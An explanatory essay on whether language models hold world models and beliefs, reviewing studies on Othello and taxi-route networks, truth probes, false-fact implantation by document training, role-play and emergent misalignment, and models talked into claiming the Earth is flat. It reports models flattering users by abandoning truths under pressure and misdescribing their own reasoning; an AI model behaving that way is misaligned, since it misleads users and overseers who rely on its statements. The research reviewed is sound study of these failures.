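Othello-GPT tracks the board very well, because if one move in the record had been different, its internal representation of the board would have been different too. But that record contains everything that happens in the game, while no prompt to a language model contains everything that happens in the world.

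### Good directions through an impossible city

Local rules can produce nearly perfect answers and still imply a world that could not exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for journeys between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, one for each stretch of street. One network learnt from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the distances, and a third from random walks. The researchers never gave the networks their map of Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections.

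The first network gave the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. A probe could usually identify the current intersection from the network's activations. The network had a map by the tests that earlier researchers had applied to Othello-GPT.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the game, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the column is full. A stricter test has to examine whole sequences of moves. For example, two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, and routes at different points should allow different ones.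 In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Trained on | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same situation treated as the same | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Routes on altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also pieced together the street map that each network's directions implied. Even the map from the network trained on random wanderings had streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few slips could have produced this, they added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

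The missing map mattered when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' turns with others that still left a way to reach the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training texts averaged about 40 tokens, so if the test routes were similar in length, only about a third of them would have included a detour. Roughly that many failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. The network trained on random walks still completed 74% of its routes when each turn had a 75% chance of being replaced.

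Othello showed the same pattern. The network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at both. This is a worry for language models because most writing resembles championship games more than random ones. For example, texts often describe the usual way to the station but very rarely the way from a side street that nobody would choose.

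Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in full-sized language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 on recognizing that such sets were equivalent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may score much higher, but the result still shows that a system can solve a puzzle without a consistent picture of the seating.

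### Planets without gravity

A consistent map still need not explain anything. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other falling and orbiting things:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn this law by learning to predict orbits. They trained it on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it hadn't been trained on.

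They then trained the model a little further on the forces acting on some planets and tested it on others. Its predictions were badly wrong, although a learner that had already picked up Newton's law should have needed only a few examples. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

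In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes that made no difference to which moves were legal. This suggests that the networks had learned just enough about the board to make legal moves, which is what their original training had rewarded.

Some of the failure with planets came from how the data was encoded. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) noticed that the 2025 study had cut each axis of space into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. The encoding didn't show that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and the network never learnt this properly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors to the training inputs so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

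Their network then learnt different things depending on how many past positions it received. When it received the last 100, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. When it received only the last two, its activations encoded the force. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction, because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

So a network without Newton's law may still have a world model. The ellipse version made better long-range predictions than the force version, and its predictions depended on the real shape of the orbit. But the ellipse version wouldn't help if a second star came near, because the planet would then leave its ellipse. The force version's success is also limited. Liu and colleagues gave the central body the same mass in every simulation, so their network didn't have to work out masses, whereas the one in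 the 2025 study did. They also gave their network a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which Newton's predecessors didn't know.

### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Board games and orbits are small worlds with exact rules, and Millière and Buckner describe it as more controversial whether general language models have similar structures for the real one. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied one thing that such a structure would have to capture, namely what can happen and what can't. They sorted events into four categories:

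- probable, such as chilling a drink using ice
- improbable, such as chilling it using snow
- impossible, such as chilling it using fire
- inconceivable, such as chilling it using yesterday

The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in the part that changed the category. They recorded a model's activations at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result is a vector, or direction, from one category to the other. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along the vector.

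In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors sorted sentences at least as well as the models' probabilities did, and sometimes much better. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but "microscope" often occurs near "research", so the model's word probabilities are misleading. With "traveller" in place of "microscope", the sentence is merely improbable. The vectors reliably separated such pairs. Lepori and colleagues had built the vectors from violations of physics, but they also worked on biological impossibilities, such as somebody being born with two wings.

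Some evidence suggests that models use this information. After "Someone fed the child with a", one small model's most likely continuations included "spoon" and "bottle of milk". When the researchers added the vector for the inconceivable, the most likely continuations included "smile". Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and some of the altered continuations were fragments.

They also fitted a formula to predict, from a sentence's position along the vectors, how many people would call the event it describes possible. They tested each fit on a scenario they had left out of it.

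| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Prediction from the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% |

People have stayed awake for more than ten days, so five days is possible, but only about half of the participants thought so. The vectors predict this disagreement fairly well, so they carry information about what people think is possible. People are usually right about that, but when they are wrong, a match between the vectors and their judgments isn't evidence that the model tracks what is actually possible. Whether models also have internal signals for truth is a separate question.

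### People's maps have gaps too

Psychologists have long asked similar questions about animals and people. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats soon took the right route as reliably as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learnt the layout without any reward. Tolman argued in 1948 that rats and people both form "cognitive maps".

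One of his experiments resembles the taxi networks' detours. Rats learnt a roundabout path to food, and the experimenters then blocked it and opened 18 new paths fanning out in different directions. About a third of the rats chose the path that led almost straight to the food, far more than chose any other. But a lamp stood near the food, so some of them may just have headed for the light. Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success.

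People can navigate well with a mental map that could not be drawn accurately on a flat sheet of paper. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets walk through a maze with two invisible "wormholes", which moved them smoothly between different parts of the maze, so that no flat map could show it. The participants learnt their way around without noticing anything impossible. When the researchers hid the maze and asked them to walk directly to an object, they set off in directions that the wormholes had distorted. The researchers concluded that people mostly remember a network of places joined by paths, with a rough distance and angle for each link, and don't fit the links together into one consistent layout.

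This makes human maps look like the taxi network's, but the participants' impossible geometry was largely accurate, because the maze really did have wormholes. The taxi network's directions implied flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. The experiment is good evidence that people don't check their maps for overall consistency, but it doesn't show that they invent streets.

People's grasp of how things work is much patchier than their grasp of where things are. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding much lower. Ratings changed much less for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion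 of explanatory depth. They attributed it partly to people confusing what they know with what they could find out by looking at the device. Someone who can't explain from memory how a toilet flushes can often work it out by lifting the lid of the cistern.

As Lepori and colleagues point out, human intuitions about physics also contain errors, though the intuitions are good enough for ordinary life. Young children have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, and that distinction was also the last to appear in the language models during training.

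Neither people nor networks have one complete model of the world. People's models are most dependable for the space around them and the objects they handle, where they have made many mistakes and seen the results. They are least dependable for hidden mechanisms and things people know only by name. Networks seem to do best when their training covered a small world thoroughly, including its unusual positions, as training on random games of Othello did. They do worse when the training data followed a few common routes. A language model may therefore have a fuller account of how a lock works than most lock owners, but a worse model of the streets around the footbridge than a child who plays there.

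## Test whether a stated belief is held, or only said

A language model could contain an accurate map of the streets around the footbridge and still give directions that don't use it. Similarly, a walker who has just seen the barrier may tell a rival that the bridge is open. She doesn't believe this false statement, so we can't use it to judge how well her beliefs track the truth. Some philosophers think that a model has no beliefs behind its statements.

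### The charge of indifference

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells the people of a town that they make it a wonderful place. He has no idea whether this is true, and he doesn't care whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

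In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to ChatGPT. They prefer it to "hallucination", which suggests that the model misperceives something. They call bullshit "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, as the politician does. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. Fania Pascal gave an example of the soft kind when she told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She didn't know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to make him think she did.

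Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because a program can't care about truth and its developers designed it to produce convincing text. They don't think connecting it to a database would help, since the model would use the entries only to make its text more convincing. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which would require the model to have something like intentions.

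*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone during post-training, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training doesn't push the model towards true answers as such. This is too strong, since raters often mark down mistakes they recognise, and automatic checks reward correct code and mathematics however clumsy the wording. The claim is most plausible for subjects that raters know little about.

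Fisher argues more moderately that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but need not if they have suitable guardrails. Whether a particular model does so depends on how it works, just as with people it depends on the speaker.

Researchers can test whether a model is indifferent to truth by looking for something inside it that separates true statements from false ones and affects its output. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure this indifference. Any such measure needs evidence of what the model takes to be true that doesn't come from the statement being tested.

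Someone can also track the truth without caring about it. A politician who reads out whatever his researchers have checked may not care whether it's true, but his speech would have been different if the facts had been.

### What would show that a belief is held

Many of the researchers who test models for beliefs are guided by interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if assuming that it does, and that it acts rationally, predicts its behaviour well enough. Others also want evidence about what happens inside. Between them they look for four things:

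- Consistency: the system gives compatible answers when the wording of the question changes.
- Action: its decisions fit its statements.
- Resistance to pressure: it doesn't drop the claim merely because somebody objects.
- An internal state: something inside it distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it takes to be false, and influences its answers.

None of these tests is enough alone. For example, a good liar sticks consistently to a claim they don't believe, and a sensible person gives up a sincere belief when they hear a good objection.

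### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested consistency and action together in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model received every case with 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

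Many of the decision prompts were the same problem in different words. One was an instruction to act if the probability of disease was above 20%. In another, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as testing a healthy one. Another was a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. Someone who cares only about the average result should switch decisions at 20% in all three, because at that probability the expected gain (0.2 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.8 × 1).

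Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a decision, they used this formula:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β is always positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers to the different prompts were largely unrelated, no single number could reproduce them.

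The researchers worked out z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Weaker models also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

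This is strong evidence against the idea that capable models just produce whatever sounds good in reply to each prompt. But the "actions" were also text, and no patient was tested as a result. A model could also be consistently wrong about who the werewolf is and still score well. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

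### A direction for truth

Evidence from inside the network could address part of that doubt. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied the activations of Llama models as they processed simple statements, such as those about which country a city is in. The activations for true and false statements lay towards opposite ends of a single direction. A probe like those used on Othello-GPT could learn this direction from statements on one topic and use it to classify statements on another as true or false. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along this direction, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

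Other researchers doubt that such probes detect truth itself. True sentences tend to be more common and more plausible than false ones, and a probe could be detecting those qualities instead. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that two earlier truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". The direction may also depend on the format of the text. In one Llama model, a probe trained on plain sentences ranked true statements in a chat above false ones 92% of the time at a late layer, but did no better than chance at several earlier layers.

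In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether such internal states affect a model's answers. They gave the model prompts that contradicted what it had learnt, such as a report attributed to the BBC that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasoned, they translated its activations into words and counted how often "Paris" and "New York" appeared. The more dominant candidate predicted the final answer. Strengthening one candidate inside the network steered the answer to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

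So the internal state does influence the answer, but it is less clear that this state is a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for any concept that emerges in the activations. Someone who hears that New York is the capital of France will think of New York without believing the claim.

### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can test for belief more directly by giving a model a new one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They compared three methods:

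- Prompting: they put the most persuasive case they could find for the false fact into the model's instructions.
- Editing: they used a program that changes particular weights to replace one fact with another.
- Document training: they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

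They then checked whether the model used the false fact without a reminder. For the cake temperature, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The model usually used the false fact after prompting or document training, but mostly did not after editing.

But prompting often failed under pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the document-trained model usually kept it and sometimes argued that the second model should accept it too. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The model's reasoning included the usual advice of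 350°F for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Document training was much less effective when the false fact contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A person who reasons one way in an exam and another way outside it is inconsistent in a similar way.

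Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or from documents. In a more demanding test, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller model with 20 implanted false facts and 20 implanted true ones. They trained probes to detect the false facts and tested each probe on a subject it had not been trained on. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Detecting a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have responded to the wording of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

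*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to produce the same depth of belief with a prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents while its instructions stated the relevant fact, so that it would learn to take any fact stated there for granted. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still abandoned the belief when someone pushed back over several turns.

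The cake belief passes most of the tests for being held, but it doesn't track the truth. The researchers would have written the same documents whatever temperature cakes need, so the model's belief depends on what they decided, not on how baking works. People are in the same position when they sincerely believe something that a trusted teacher made up.

### Playing Darwin

A model can also state a falsehood because it is playing a part. For example, it will deny any knowledge of DNA when playing Charles Darwin in 1882. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a part also changes what the model believes. For each of 15 characters from the past, they collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and false statements on the same topics that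 the character would have rejected.

They took three measurements. They used a truth probe to place each statement on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. To test the false belief's resistance to challenge, they started the model's side of a conversation by stating the belief, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

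| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 answers in character, the model gave its name, birthplace and occupation in character 98% of the time. When challenged, it stood by 65% of the character's true beliefs but soon gave up the false ones. It often gave them up while staying in character, as if Darwin had been persuaded that there is no aether.

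Open Character Training trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself in the character's voice. After this training, the model defended the character's false beliefs much more often, and the probe's scores for those beliefs moved closer to its scores for true statements.

Emergent misalignment, unlike role-play, is a general turn towards harmful answers that can follow narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. The table's probe figure covers false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while the other two figures cover a wider range of falsehoods. The model defended these falsehoods more often than it defended ordinary truths (56% against 35%), so its defence of them wasn't just a general refusal to back down.

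Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. But the probe and the conversations also agreed to some extent on individual statements. Among the characters' false beliefs, the model defended about 7% of those with probe scores one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above it. This relationship is weak, but it makes it less likely that the probe was measuring something irrelevant. For ordinary role-play, at least, the best explanation is that the model says things that differ from what it represents as true, whereas a system indifferent to truth would have no such representation.

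### Talking a model out of arithmetic

The experiments with implanted facts and characters tested recently added beliefs. Other beliefs ought to be much harder to shift because so much else depends on them. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which those near the centre are harder to revise than those near the edge. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared certainties such as "I have hands" to hinges, which must stay fixed for a door to turn.

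In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for such beliefs in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They tried to get each model to accept that 2 + 2 = 5, the Earth is flat, evolution is false, the Moon landing was fake and Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They used social pressure and general arguments about knowledge, but offered no evidence. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment in at least one of five runs.

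Every model gave in on every proposition. Most of the earlier models did so within three to eight turns, often in response to appeals to friendship. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat Earth where the Sun passes overhead like a lamp across a ceiling.

Some of the later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted this kind of pressure. The researchers moved them by arguing that their claims come from training data, that they can't check their own reasoning without relying on that same reasoning, and that they therefore can't justify rejecting any claim, even 2 + 2 = 5. If a model still resisted, the researchers criticised how it argued until it gave in.

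The argument about checking one's own reasoning resembles Plantinga's doubt about human faculties. Few people give up arithmetic when they hear it. They can admit they have no answer to the argument and still believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models did this when they gave in.

The study shows that these models' answers can fail in this way, but not how often, because it doesn't report rates. It also didn't test people in the same conversations. It counts suspending judgment the same as asserting that the Earth is flat, which is a much larger change. Nobody examined the models' activations when they changed their answers. The models may have been playing along with the user, as the model playing Darwin did, while still representing the Earth as round.

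### Beliefs that lean on other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, offer a way to predict which beliefs will shift. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although it looks just as strong by itself. They define the stability of a belief P as

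γ(P) = share of the other statements x for which P(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief

The statements x are those that the model either believes or has no settled view about. If there were 200 such statements, and the belief about Oslo stayed above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability would be 0.75. To estimate each conditional probability, Dies and colleagues gave the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to its activations. The probe could output "true", "false" or "neither". "Neither" is needed because some statements are about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk, and an ordinary truth probe would have to classify them as true or false.

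In a test of 12 open-weight models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical score of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

To see whether the score predicted behaviour, they paired beliefs that the model supported equally strongly but that differed in stability, then challenged each belief three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). Most of these differences were small and uncertain, though. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one.

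The results give some support to the idea that a model's beliefs are interconnected, as Quine thought people's are. A high stability score is not always good, because a false belief that survives every objection would also score high.

### "I believe" and "I know"

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 models then available understood what a belief is, which is different from having beliefs. They used 13,000 questions. In a typical one, a user says he believes that cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis, and the model is asked whether he believes it. The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the user's belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. They did better when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary, answering correctly 80.7% of the time.

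A larger version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covered 24 models. Those released from May 2024 onwards scored 95% on questions about other people's false beliefs, but only 62.6% on questions about the user's own. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

Some of the mistakes may occur because the question is odd. People don't normally ask what they have just said they believe, and a model trained to correct misinformation may treat the question as a request to check the fact. Even so, the mistakes are hard to reconcile with indifference to truth. The models went wrong because the truth of the claim about knuckles affected an answer that should have depended only on what the user said.

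### People on the same tests

People don't do especially well when psychologists check whether what people say matches what they believe and why they believe it. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. His 123 participants went along with the group on about 37% of these trials, though people working alone almost never made a mistake. Some said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. Like the models that gave way to appeals to friendship, the participants who went along had received no new evidence about the lines.

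Repetition can also make people more inclined to believe something. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, on a scale of 1 to 7, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating for statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings for new statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made participants more likely to accept that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, even when they knew that the skirt is called a kilt. Training a model on thousands of documents about hot ovens is also repetition, on a much larger scale.

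People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, or about a quarter if we include those they later said they had suspected. On the other switched trials, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

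Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness, and it occurs with moral opinions as well as faces. In 2012, they and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people for their views on moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements on the form. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

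The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga found a more striking case among patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. He and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, P.S., a chicken's foot on the side that only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene on the side that only his right could see. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His right hemisphere had picked the shovel because of the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the snow. P.S. explained the shovel by saying, without hesitation, that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations the interpreter, and thinks everybody has one.

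These explanations are confabulations, which are fluent, sincere-sounding accounts that are not based on what they describe. Language models also confabulate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

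### Many characters and one life

So neither people nor models can always be trusted to report what they believe or why. People differ from models in how far they must rely on one set of beliefs for everything they do. An actor playing Darwin can deny every evening that DNA exists, but the next day she may take a DNA test and act on the result. When she stops acting, she returns to a single body, memory and set of plans, all of which depend on what she really thinks. She may hold contradictory beliefs, but acting on one can show her that another is wrong.

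A model can play thousands of characters at once in separate conversations, and what it outputs in one has no effect on the others. This makes it hard to decide whether beliefs belong to the weights, the character or the single conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having two models reason about each case several times, then asking for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made after another. The weights therefore supply a shared set of beliefs, which each conversation can alter.

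Changes to a model's stated beliefs don't last as they do in people. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues found that people who had accepted a false version of their political views still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. If a user persuades a model that the Earth is flat, it will usually say the Earth is round in the next conversation, because its weights have not changed. This protects the next user from the error. But if somebody gives the model a good reason to think the footbridge has closed, the next user will still get the old answer unless some software has saved the correction.

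## Score confidence and forecasts against what happens

A walker can sincerely believe that the footbridge is closed and still be far too sure of it. If she is right only three times out of four when she says she is certain, people who rely on her will take risks they would otherwise avoid. A model can also be too sure, and it can show how confident it is by stating an answer flatly, attaching a percentage to it or declining to answer. We can therefore score people and models on how well their confidence matches their results, as well as on how often they are right.

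### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen, about 20% of the things she calls 20% likely happen, and so on. It's possible to be calibrated without knowing much, so forecasters usually prefer a score that also rewards telling one case from another. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950:

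Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose workers close the footbridge on 3 mornings out of 10, and each night three neighbours forecast whether it will close the next morning. Ada knows only how often the bridge closes. Ben and Cleo have noticed that it closes only when a works van is parked nearby, which happens on 5 of the 10 mornings. Cleo, however, treats the van as proof that the bridge will close.

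| | Forecast with a van (3 closures in 5) | Forecast without a van (0 in 5) | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% | 0% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast would be the same whether or not the bridge was about to close, so it doesn't track the closures. Ben's forecasts track them to some extent. Cleo has the same information as Ben but loses almost all the benefit by being overconfident.

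The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Ben thinks a closure is 60% likely, he can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for saying so, but 0.40 for claiming to be certain.

### Why models guess

Language models often answer confidently when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when the birthday actually falls. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training.

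Their argument about pretraining assumes that every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random falsehoods, and use the base model as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

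share of false output ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements that pass and how often those statements appear in the text. Next-token training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling those probabilities. So a well-trained base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

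Kalai and colleagues can estimate the minimum share of birthdays that a base model will get wrong. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in an obituary. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of such one-off cases to estimate how much a sample has missed. Here it implies that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that imitates the text well will write about such people just as often and will have to supply dates it had no way to learn, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

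This result is about imitating text, so some systems can still avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. A person who had read the same obituaries and had to name a date for everybody would do no better than a network, so the result doesn't reveal a weakness special to networks.

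Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the probability that a guess is right, then

- guessing earns p points on average, and
- "I don't know" earns 0.

Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is therefore worth making. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A guess then earns

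p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2.

The calculation shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of current models' guessing is due to such grading. OpenAI's 2023 graphs for GPT-4 fit the account fairly well. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

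### How often current models guess

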